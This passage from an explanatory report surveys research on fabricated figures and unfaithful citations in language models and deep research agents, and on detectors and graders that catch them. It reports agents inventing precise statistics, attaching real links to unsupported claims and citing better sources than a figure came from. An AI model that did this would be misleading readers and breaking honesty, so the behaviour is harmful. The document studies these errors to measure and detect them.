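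Its rates are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, because the largest of the twelve had 70 billion parameters and none was commercial. Earlier research that Naboulsi cites found that 55% of references in GPT-3.5's answers to academic questions were fabricated, compared with 18% in GPT-4's, so better models can invent much less.

### Citations that did not produce the claim

A model might recall a fact from training and then cite a page that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the page supports the claim, but it is not faithful because the model did not use the page to produce the claim. A model might also cite a real page for a number it made up.

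van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told it to cite the document only if it used it. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop:

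score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket in that run. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. The model's early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model's citation of a page can come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

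This helps explain how a page about poetry could end up cited for a claim about poetry and memory because the name matches, even if the finding doesn't. However, the study covers one small model from 2024, mostly on questions with a single short answer, and larger models may use a page's content more directly. Many parts of the model also contributed to the decision, and the method could not always distinguish a push towards citing from a push against ending the sentence.

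### Where errors enter a report with several authors

Deep research products often divide the work among several agents, which are copies of one or more models, each with its own job. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. Each step can lose a qualification or a source.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared sampled sentences with the material each agent had received, and counted a sentence as a mistake if that material did not fully support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. They then worked backwards from faulty sentences in the final reports to find where each error began.

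| System | Agent | Model | Sampled output with a mistake (%) | Share of final-report errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q | Summary of several pages | Tavily search tool | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 | 47.4 |
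| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 | 0 |
| MS-Agent | Summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 | 0 |

Agents that summarised a single page made the fewest mistakes. Even GPT-5 nano, a very small model, almost never made any, while 62% of the sentences in AI-Q's summaries of several pages contained a mistake. Combining sources seems to be much harder than condensing one, although different models did the two tasks.

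In AI-Q, the orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher but received 84.7% of the blame for errors in the final report. This is partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. The method for assigning blame also traces each error backward from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method blames only the orchestrator. It therefore probably undercounts the errors that began earlier.

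Unsupported claims made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports, compared with about 31% in AI-Q's and 11% in MS-Agent's. Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were citation problems. When Hirsch and colleagues read TrajectoryKit's reports, they repeatedly found precise, fabricated statistics attached to sources that did not contain them, which Hagar and colleagues rarely saw. Hirsch and colleagues think the likely reason for TrajectoryKit's unsupported claims is that it runs entirely on a small model, but they did not test the same system with a larger one.

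An agent can pass on an invented claim without making any new mistake. In one AI-Q report, a search summary added that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately. The reader would see a plausible sentence with three real links, none of which supported the claim about data sharing.

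A model can also credit a number to a better source than the one it came from. An AI-Q researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC's planned $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. The release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article that the researcher did not cite. The 0.5% is not fabricated under the definition used here, since the researcher had read it. But a reader who opens the link won't find it, and can't tell from the report that a social media post was one of its sources.

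These results come from 20 research tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The method agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the individual percentages are uncertain. But judging errors alone can't easily explain the large gap between summarising one page and combining many.

### Whether weak sources lead to more invention

Weak sources could plausibly cause models to invent more figures. A vague blog post gives a model a claim to repeat but no measurement, so a model writing a sentence that calls for a number would have to get one elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that, even with search, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no confident answer.

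Yu and colleagues' counts allow a rough check. GPT-5 examined each of their 200 reports for several faults. One was neglecting contradictions between sources or relying too heavily on one source, and another was making claims that the retrieved evidence did not support.

| System | Reports with unsupported claims, where the agent handled sources badly | Reports with unsupported claims, where it did not |
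|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | 9 of 10 (90%) | 16 of 90 (18%) |
| Step Deep Research | 18 of 23 (78%) | 62 of 77 (81%) |

The two faults were strongly correlated in Open Deep Research but uncorrelated in Step Deep Research. The correlation doesn't show that one fault caused the other, because a difficult task could produce both, and the same judge scored both. Yu and colleagues also did not measure whether the sources were weak, and an agent can rely too heavily even on an excellent study.

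To test directly whether weak sources increase the rate of invented figures, researchers could ask the same model the same question several times and change only the quality of the pages in its context. Some pages would give a traceable measurement and others only a vague claim, with length and relevance held equal. The researchers would then count the figures in the answers that did not appear on any page. They would also need a control with irrelevant pages, because an increase might come from the missing number rather than from the weakness of the source. Yu and colleagues' counts cannot separate those two causes, so they do not settle the question.

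## Why invented figures change between samples

A language model picks each token partly at random, so an invented figure often changes when someone asks the same question again, while a figure the model has learned usually stays the same. Asking again is therefore an easy way to check whether a figure is invented, but some false figures repeat every time and some true ones change.

### Sampling and temperature

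Suppose a model has written "the workshops improved memory by" and knows nothing about the result. It gives the values 27%, 40%, 35%, 15% and 22% probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The probability that two samples contain the same value is

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.225

so they disagree more than three times out of four. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

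*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero when one value has all the probability. For these five values it is about 1.54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), close to the maximum of ln 5, or about 1.61.

For a figure the model knows, the right value might have a probability of 0.96 and four wrong values 0.01 each. Two samples then agree with probability 0.922, and the entropy of the distribution is only 0.22 nats.

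Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. If each percentage is a single token, a temperature *T* changes its probability to

*pᵢ*(*T*) = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower temperatures favour the likeliest value. At zero, the software always picks that value.

| Temperature | Probability of the likeliest invented value | Two samples agree on the invented figure | Entropy of the invented figure (nats) | Two samples agree on the known figure |
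|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 1.54 | 0.922 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.281 | 1.40 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.737 | 0.48 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature zero, every sample gives 27%. The figure looks as stable as a known one, although the model still has no information about the workshops. For *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature zero. Annotators found something inaccurate in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Testing a figure by asking again therefore requires a higher temperature.

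Drawing more samples makes the test stricter. At temperature 1, five samples all agree on the invented figure 0.4% of the time and on the known figure 82% of the time. In this example, requiring perfect agreement would catch nearly every invented figure but also reject 18% of known ones. Detectors therefore usually score how much the samples agree instead of requiring them all to match.

### Comparing an answer with new samples

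SelfCheckGPT is an early detector of this kind. It takes an answer and draws *N* more samples from the same prompt at temperature 1. In its most accurate version, it then asks a language model whether each new sample supports each sentence of the original answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence *i* is the average over the samples:

*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *xᵢⁿ*

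If 17 of 20 samples don't support a sentence containing the 27% figure, the sentence scores 0.85 and is probably invented.

Manakul and colleagues measured how well these scores ranked inaccurate sentences above accurate ones in GPT-3's passages, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 72.96, because about 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42 with 20 samples, compared with 87.51 for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Checking each sentence against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article scored 93.59, hardly better than checking against the model's own samples.

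The Wikipedia paragraph was more useful on a harder task, finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented. There it scored 65.26, compared with 53.19 for SelfCheckGPT and 29.72 for a random ranking. A research report is also likely to mix sound and invented sentences, so SelfCheckGPT's lower score on this task may better indicate how well resampling would work on one.

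A simpler version of SelfCheckGPT finds the word in each sentence that appears least often across the samples. It scored 85.63 on the main task. It suits figures because a number that appears in only one of 21 answers can be spotted without interpreting the text. Researchers still use the method for comparison. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) applies a version that compares an answer written at temperature zero with several written at a high temperature.

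### Grouping answers by meaning

Software that compares text would count "27%", "27 percent" and "an improvement of 27 per cent" as three different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues solve this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) by measuring entropy over meanings. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

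The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 made this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If *Cᵢ* is a group and *x* is the question, then

SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*Cᵢ* | *x*) ln *P*(*Cᵢ* | *x*)

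A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. If five of ten answers give 27%, three give 40% and two give 15%, the entropy is about 1.03 nats. If all ten give 27%, even in different words, the entropy is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of closed-book questions. They scored each measure of uncertainty by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy over the wording averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698.

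Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The researchers split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Software could check a statistic in a research report in a similar way, by asking for that statistic directly instead of regenerating the whole report.

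### When two figures count as the same

Numbers are hard to group when samples give them with different precision. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. A research answer that says "about 27%" in one sample and "27.3%" in another could cause the same error.

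Comparing figures fairly means converting them to the same unit, so that $0.4 billion matches $400 million, and checking that they describe the same quantity for the same population and period. "60% of firms close" and "40% of firms survive" are the same finding, but a 27% improvement in recall and a 27% share of participants are unrelated. A rise of 27% is different from a rise of 27 percentage points.

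Rounding can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' software compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group, which works if two answers that match a third always match each other. Rounded numbers break this rule. For example, 27% matches both 26.6% and 27.4%, but those two do not match each other. If 27% comes first, all three go into one group and the entropy is zero. If the order is 26.6%, 27.4%, 27%, they form two groups and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Rounding every figure to the coarsest precision in the set before grouping removes this dependence.

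Invented figures are harder to detect if the software counts values that are too far apart as equal. If it treated percentages within five points of each other as equal, the five invented values in the earlier example would merge into three groups, and the chance that two samples agree would rise from 0.225 to 0.385. Matching by shared text can also produce false matches. One common rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. This is reasonable for names, but it would match "7%" with "27%".

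### Four kinds of figure

Once the software has matched the figures correctly, what their stability means depends on where they came from.

| Figure | Across samples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model knows it | Stable | One value has nearly all the probability |
| Fabricated | Usually varies | Neither the context nor training settles the value |
| False, copied from a weak source | Stable while the search keeps returning that source | The page supplies the value |
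| True, found by a search or data query | Can vary | Different runs read different pages or records |

In the two illustrated answers about cyberattacks, the fabricated "2.7 times as likely" will probably change on a second run, while the 60% closure figure will probably come back if the search finds MSInfo's page again. Resampling therefore detects many invented figures, such as the 2.7, but misses many that the model repeats from weak sources, such as the 60%.

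Low entropy means the model gives nearly the same figure in each sample, but a vendor's blog in the context can make its answers as consistent as a census can. Raising the temperature doesn't help much when the page gives one clear number. Resampling would expose the copied figure only if some searches missed the weak page or returned a better one, and the model then changed its answer.

### False figures that repeat without a source

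A closed-book model can also repeat a false answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature zero and repeats in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer needs a probability of about 95% on each draw to have an even chance of appearing in all 15. Across samples, such an error looks the same as the known figure in the earlier example.

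One study tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern holds for newer models, resampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

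Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow partly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has almost no entropy. Some right answers vary, so wrong answers can look more certain than right ones.

Tan and colleagues did not establish why these errors occur, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause. A closed-book answer that repeats the 60% closure figure would be an example. However, they tested trivia and scientific facts, so their results don't show how often an invented statistic repeats. A model might well tend to produce the same number in a certain kind of sentence.

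A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But if both models read the same weak page, they may both copy its figure, so comparing their answers is much less useful for catching over-trust.

### Stable answers that a new page can change

A model that gives the same correct answer in every sample may still change it after reading misleading text. For *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob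 Palis when other agents in the prompt agreed on Palis.

The 33.8% comes from a pilot study. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues again chose questions that a model had answered correctly every time, then tested it with two kinds of interference. In one, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible alternative. In the other, they attributed the misleading material to a named type of source. The effects were smaller than in the pilot. Accuracy fell more when the stated source was a blog, an academic paper or a famous news outlet than when it was a low-credibility source such as a friend.

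To predict which answers would survive, the researchers also asked about related facts. If *p*\* is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and *p*₁ to *pₘ* are the shares for *m* related questions, their score is

*S* = *p*\* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₘ*)^(1/*m*)

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly but answers four related questions correctly in 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of samples. Resampling only the main question gives a perfect score of 1.0, while *S* is 0.6.

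The score separated firmer answers from more fragile ones. When other agents interfered, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest, although both groups had looked almost equally certain under resampling. The researchers tested facts about people and other entities. For a statistic, the related questions might ask for the study's year and sample size, but this use is untested.

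These results are a reason not to judge a model's reliability with search from tests without it. A figure can be the same in every closed-book sample and still change when a search returns a page that contradicts it. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when they altered search results about facts their models could already state correctly.

### When the search changes

Resampling a system that uses search repeats the search as well as the writing. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's queries barely overlap from one run to the next, and even the same query can return different pages. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine's results for one query differed noticeably within a short interval, and differed more when the researchers repeated it a week later.

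A true figure can change between samples when searches return different sources. If someone asks what share of small firms has had a data breach, one search might return the Identity Theft Resource Center's 58% from 2021, and another might return a survey that defines a breach more narrowly. Both answers could match their sources, and a resampling test would still flag the figure as unstable.

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, show how much a whole report can change. On 27 April 2026 they gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They compared each pair of reports with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either:

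*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The median was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. The reports cited a median of 79 addresses each, so a typical pair of reports shared only one or two. Well-known groups of attackers recurred most often, while security products and techniques rarely did.

This result comes from one prompt on one system, and Pykälä and Kaski counted entities, not figures. Two web addresses may also lead to the same article or support the same claim. But if most of a report's contents change from run to run, a figure may be missing from the second report just because that report covers something else. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that the model invented it, which is another reason to ask about each figure separately.

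Pykälä and Kaski could not tell how much of the change came from the search and how much from the writing. A tester who controls the system can separate the two by saving the retrieved pages and resampling only the answer. If a figure changes while the pages stay the same, the writing step is responsible, and invention is a likely cause. If it changes only when the search runs again, the tester should compare the pages each search returned. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well models organise material into taxonomies, supports this approach. With fixed input, one of its scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points across three runs for each of the 12 models. Scores varied more when the agents did their own searches.

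### Three counts of the same virus sequences

A model can return different figures for the same data query even when a correct answer exists. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes a study of virus databases in which Claude Sonnet 4 received the same prompt three times. The prompt was a request for Ebola sequences collected from people in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. Claude returned 106 sequences, then 15, then 5, while the correct number was 266.

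All three counts were wrong, but they were probably not invented in the way the 27% was. The agent retrieved real sequences from a database, and each count may have been accurate for what it had downloaded. Luebbert attributes most of the variation in the study to how the databases are built, which makes it easy for an agent to stop partway through a long download or apply a filter incorrectly.

The differences affected later analysis. The researchers estimated from manually retrieved sequences that the viruses in the outbreak shared a common ancestor in January 2014. Using one of Claude's sets moved that date to 1922. Using the set of 106, which looked plausible but lacked the sequences from Guinea, moved it to April 2014.

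The underlying preprint by Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, covers six AI systems and 120 such queries, each run three times. In one query, three influenza sequences from Korea met all the conditions, but their location field was empty, their region field contained "Asia", and Korea appeared only in the virus name. An agent would therefore count none of them if it filtered only by location, and three if it also searched the names.

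Nasri and colleagues measured stability from the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the three counts:

stability = 1 / (1 + *σ*/*μ*)

Identical counts score 1. Claude's three Ebola counts score below 0.5, because their standard deviation is larger than their mean.

The researchers then told the same systems to use gget virus, a tool they had built that always runs a given query the same way. Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 16.9% to 92.8%, and every system's average stability was at least 0.92. Most of the earlier variation therefore came from how the agents queried the data. The researchers have an interest in their tool doing well, and one works at Anthropic, but they had established the correct counts by hand in the database's web interface.

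Newer models were much steadier without the tool. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average stability of 0.93 and an accuracy of 83.2%. GPT-5.5 had a stability of 1.00 after rounding, but an accuracy of 91.3%. It must therefore have repeated the same or nearly the same wrong count on some queries, and asking it again would not have exposed those errors.

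## How a grader detects both failures

Resampling catches many invented figures, but it misses figures that the model copies from the same weak page every time. Detecting both failures requires a grader, a person or second language model that scores answers against written criteria. The grader needs to see the evidence as well as the answer, because a sentence based on a vendor's guess can be worded exactly like one based on a census.

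### A procedure in seven steps

None of the graders described below carries out this whole procedure, though most of the steps appear in at least one of them.

| Step | What the grader needs | What it misses without this |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer into single claims | The question and the full answer | One false figure in a paragraph that is otherwise right |
| 2. Open each citation | The page as the model read it, saved with its date | Dead links, and pages that have changed since |
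| 3. Test citation support | The claim, the whole cited page and every other page the model retrieved | Fabricated figures beside real links |
| 4. Classify the source | Its author, publisher and purpose, and the subject of the claim | Over-trust of a weak page that matches the answer exactly |
| 5. Trace the claim towards its primary source | The page's own references and a search tool | Respectable pages that repeat an untraceable number, and copies that look like confirmations |
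| 6. Compare the stated confidence with the evidence | The exact wording of the answer and the results of steps 3 to 5 | Flat statements of doubtful claims |
| 7. Compare the figure across samples | Several answers written from the same saved pages | Invented figures that the grader cannot check against a page |

Splitting an answer into claims can remove the words that made it accurate. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "One consultant believes many firms never recover." The grader should check whether the consultant believes this. If it shortens the claim to "many firms never recover", it will look for evidence of a claim that isn't in the answer. A claim about a figure should also keep the figure's unit, population and period.

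A figure missing from the cited page may appear on another retrieved page, be calculated from other figures, or come from training data, so the grader needs a separate label for each case. If a product doesn't release the full list of pages it read, the grader can report only that the listed sources don't contain the figure.

Tracing takes the most work because each page may lead to another. The grader stops when it reaches either the original source of the number, with an explanation of how it was produced, or a page that gives no source. It should also record loops, in which two pages cite each other.

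### The 60% closure figure

Illustration A, the claim that about 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack, would pass the first three steps if it linked to MSInfo's post. The grader would first doubt the figure when classifying the source, because MSInfo is a vendor that offers no evidence for it. Tracing the figure would confirm the doubt, since none of the known trails leads to a study. The answer states the figure without qualification, so the grader should mark it as over-trust.

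If the answer had used the "half" version and cited the footnoted statement by Aguilar, the securities commissioner, a grader that rated sources by type would have scored it highly. A grader would find the problem only by tracing the claim back through its citations, which end in uncited testimony and an infographic.

To check the "2.7 times as likely" in Illustration B, the grader looks for the number on the cited page, then on the other retrieved pages, and then tries to derive it from figures on those pages. If these checks fail, it asks the model again with the same pages. A different value, such as 3.4, makes fabrication very likely. If the model repeats 2.7, the figure may still be fabricated, since models sometimes give the same false answer in every sample.

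The procedure must also pass good answers, such as one that mentions the 60% figure and explains that nobody can trace it. A grader that only searched for known false figures would flag both this answer and Illustration A, because they contain the same number.

### Graders that stop at the cited page

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a grader for the first three steps. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, extracts each link and the sentences it belongs to. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the software attaches it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. The grader then gives each pair of sentence and page a score of 1 or 0 on three questions:

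- whether the link opens
- whether the page is about the same topic, judged from its first 5,000 characters
- whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence

A language model judges the last two. A sentence scores 0 for its facts if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the judge uncertain. The table shows the results for 14 models and the share of questions on which each produced a report with valid citations.

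| Model | Produced a cited report (%) | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
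| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links almost always opened and usually led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of those pages supported the sentence that cited them. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page contains the number.

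The paper calls the last score factual accuracy, but the score measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. A true sentence linked to the wrong page scores 0, and the 60% claim linked to MSInfo's post would score 1.

Parts of the design probably make the scores too low. The grader judges each page separately, so a sentence that draws on two pages can fail twice. Suppose an answer says that a firm's revenue rose from $2 million to $3 million and cites one annual report for each year. Neither report contains both numbers, so a strict judge would score both pairs 0 even though the two reports together support the sentence. The grader also attaches each link to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page could fail on claims the link was never meant to cover.

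The number of questions is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but no whole number out of 130 gives 83.3% or 96.7%, while 25 out of 30 gives the first and 29 out of 30 gives the second. If each model answered only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares with working links and with relevant content both stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but longer searches should also produce more sentences that combine several pages, and this grader marks those down. The researchers also give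 no citation counts. Since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, the results at the lowest limit may rest on very few citations.

A grader can avoid some of these problems by comparing each statement with every source in the list. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, did this for search products and deep research agents, using GPT-5 as the judge. They filled in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first records which sources the statement cites, and the second records which sources support it. Putting the grids together separates different errors:

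| | The source supports the statement | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement cites the source | Correct citation | Wrong citation |
| The statement does not cite the source | Possible missing citation | No error |

If no source supports the statement in a row, that statement may be fabricated. A true figure with the wrong link shows up as a citation error instead, as long as the right page is in the list.

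Citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across the systems. The share of statements that no listed source supported reached 74.6% for You.com's deep research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to believe, because when Zhan and colleagues checked its agent against the pages it had retrieved, only 9.8% of its claims lacked support. The two studies used different questions and versions and split the text differently, but a tenfold gap suggests that how support is measured has a large effect. Failed page extraction could be one cause, since DeepTRACE could not read about 15% of web addresses and left those pages out of any calculation that needed their text.

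DeepTRACE also scores how confident an answer sounds, from 1 to 5. It counts a one-sided answer to a debate question as overconfident if the answer scores 5. This catches some bad answers, but it compares confidence with the balance of the answer, not the strength of the evidence. It would miss the 60% claim because that claim answers a factual question.

### Graders that judge the source as well

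Some graders score the quality of sources separately from citation support, as Vykopal and colleagues did with outlet ratings. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored both for each citation, so they could count how often one was good and the other bad. They took 11,200 questions from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from five providers. After they had fetched the cited pages and removed unusable text, 761,495 citations remained. GPT-4o mini classified them, and each citation received three scores from 1 to 5:

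- alignment, or whether the purpose of the page suits the question
- suitability, or whether this type of source is credible for this subject
- fidelity, or how accurately the sentence reflects the page

The first two scores come from fixed tables. The suitability table has a score for each combination of subject and publication type, so a personal blog can be acceptable for cooking and unacceptable for medicine. Panels of ten specialists per subject rated every cell, and every score in the tables was less than two points from their consensus. Fidelity uses a five-level scale so that the judge can distinguish an invented claim from a real one that has lost a qualifier. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

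Citations failed on fidelity 30.6% of the time, on suitability 27.1% and on alignment 5.1%. Suitability failures were nearly twice as common on subjects such as medicine and finance, where bad advice does the most harm. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misrepresented its sources in 12.3%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether a grader measures fidelity or suitability.

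About 53% of the citations Seo and colleagues studied failed on at least one measure. About 23% failed on suitability or alignment but passed on fidelity, so a grader that only compared sentences with the cited pages would have missed them. Seo and colleagues report how many citations failed on only one measure and how many failed on all three, and the other overlaps can be calculated by subtraction.

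The overlaps between failures don't quite support Seo and colleagues' description of the three kinds as statistically independent. They base that description on the share of citations that failed on everything, 0.42%, which equals the product of the three separate rates. But about 6.6% of citations failed on both fidelity and suitability, somewhat less than the 8.3% that independence predicts. This difference fits the contrast between GPT-5 and Haiku.

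In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so a reader couldn't tell from the conclusion which answers were well sourced. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations were unfaithful to the source.

The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and forums blocked them most often, so the researchers describe their failure rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for suitability, since forums tend to score badly. But there is no obvious reason why models would misrepresent forums more than other pages, so the true fidelity rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

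This grader would probably object to MSInfo's post as a source for the 60% claim, because a promotional page is poorly suited to a factual question. It would probably accept Aguilar's statement, which comes from an official institution and is meant to inform. Like the graders of Onweller and Narayanan Venkit, it doesn't check anything beyond the cited page.

### A scale of sources

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, went further back, because human experts traced the figures before any model saw the questions. Each of their 100 tasks is a table of eight entities, such as carmakers, and eight questions about each one. The experts wrote a reference answer for every cell and assigned each supporting source to one of four tiers:

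- T1: primary filings, official disclosures and final regulatory rules
- T2: research with a published method, and formal industry or statistical datasets
- T3: reputable media and research by investment banks and brokers
- T4: informal or unverified sources

They also recorded whether the sources for a cell agreed, disagreed or offered only one independent view.

An advantage of the scale is that T2 depends on a published method, not the publisher's fame. A vendor's survey could qualify if the vendor explained how it chose its sample, and NCSA's infographic would fall into T4. But a grader has to assign a source's tier relative to a particular claim, because a hearing transcript is a primary source for what a witness said but not for how many firms close.

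DeepWeb-Bench applies its tiers to the reference answers, so it does not score the sources a model chooses. It penalizes invented precision on cells that have no answer because the company doesn't disclose the quantity. On these cells, any precise value scores 0, a wide range with an explanation of the estimate scores 0.5, and a justified "not available" scores 1. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Xie and colleagues classed 38% of the weaker models' errors as "hallucinated precision", while the most common error in the stronger models was an incomplete calculation, at 31%.

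Other scales rely more heavily on reputation. *JADE* (2026), a method for evaluating professional tasks, sorts web domains into four tiers with a base score for each. It then averages the scores of the cited sources, giving the *i*th source a weight of 1/*i*:

*Q* = Σ (*Sᵢ* / *i*) / Σ (1 / *i*)

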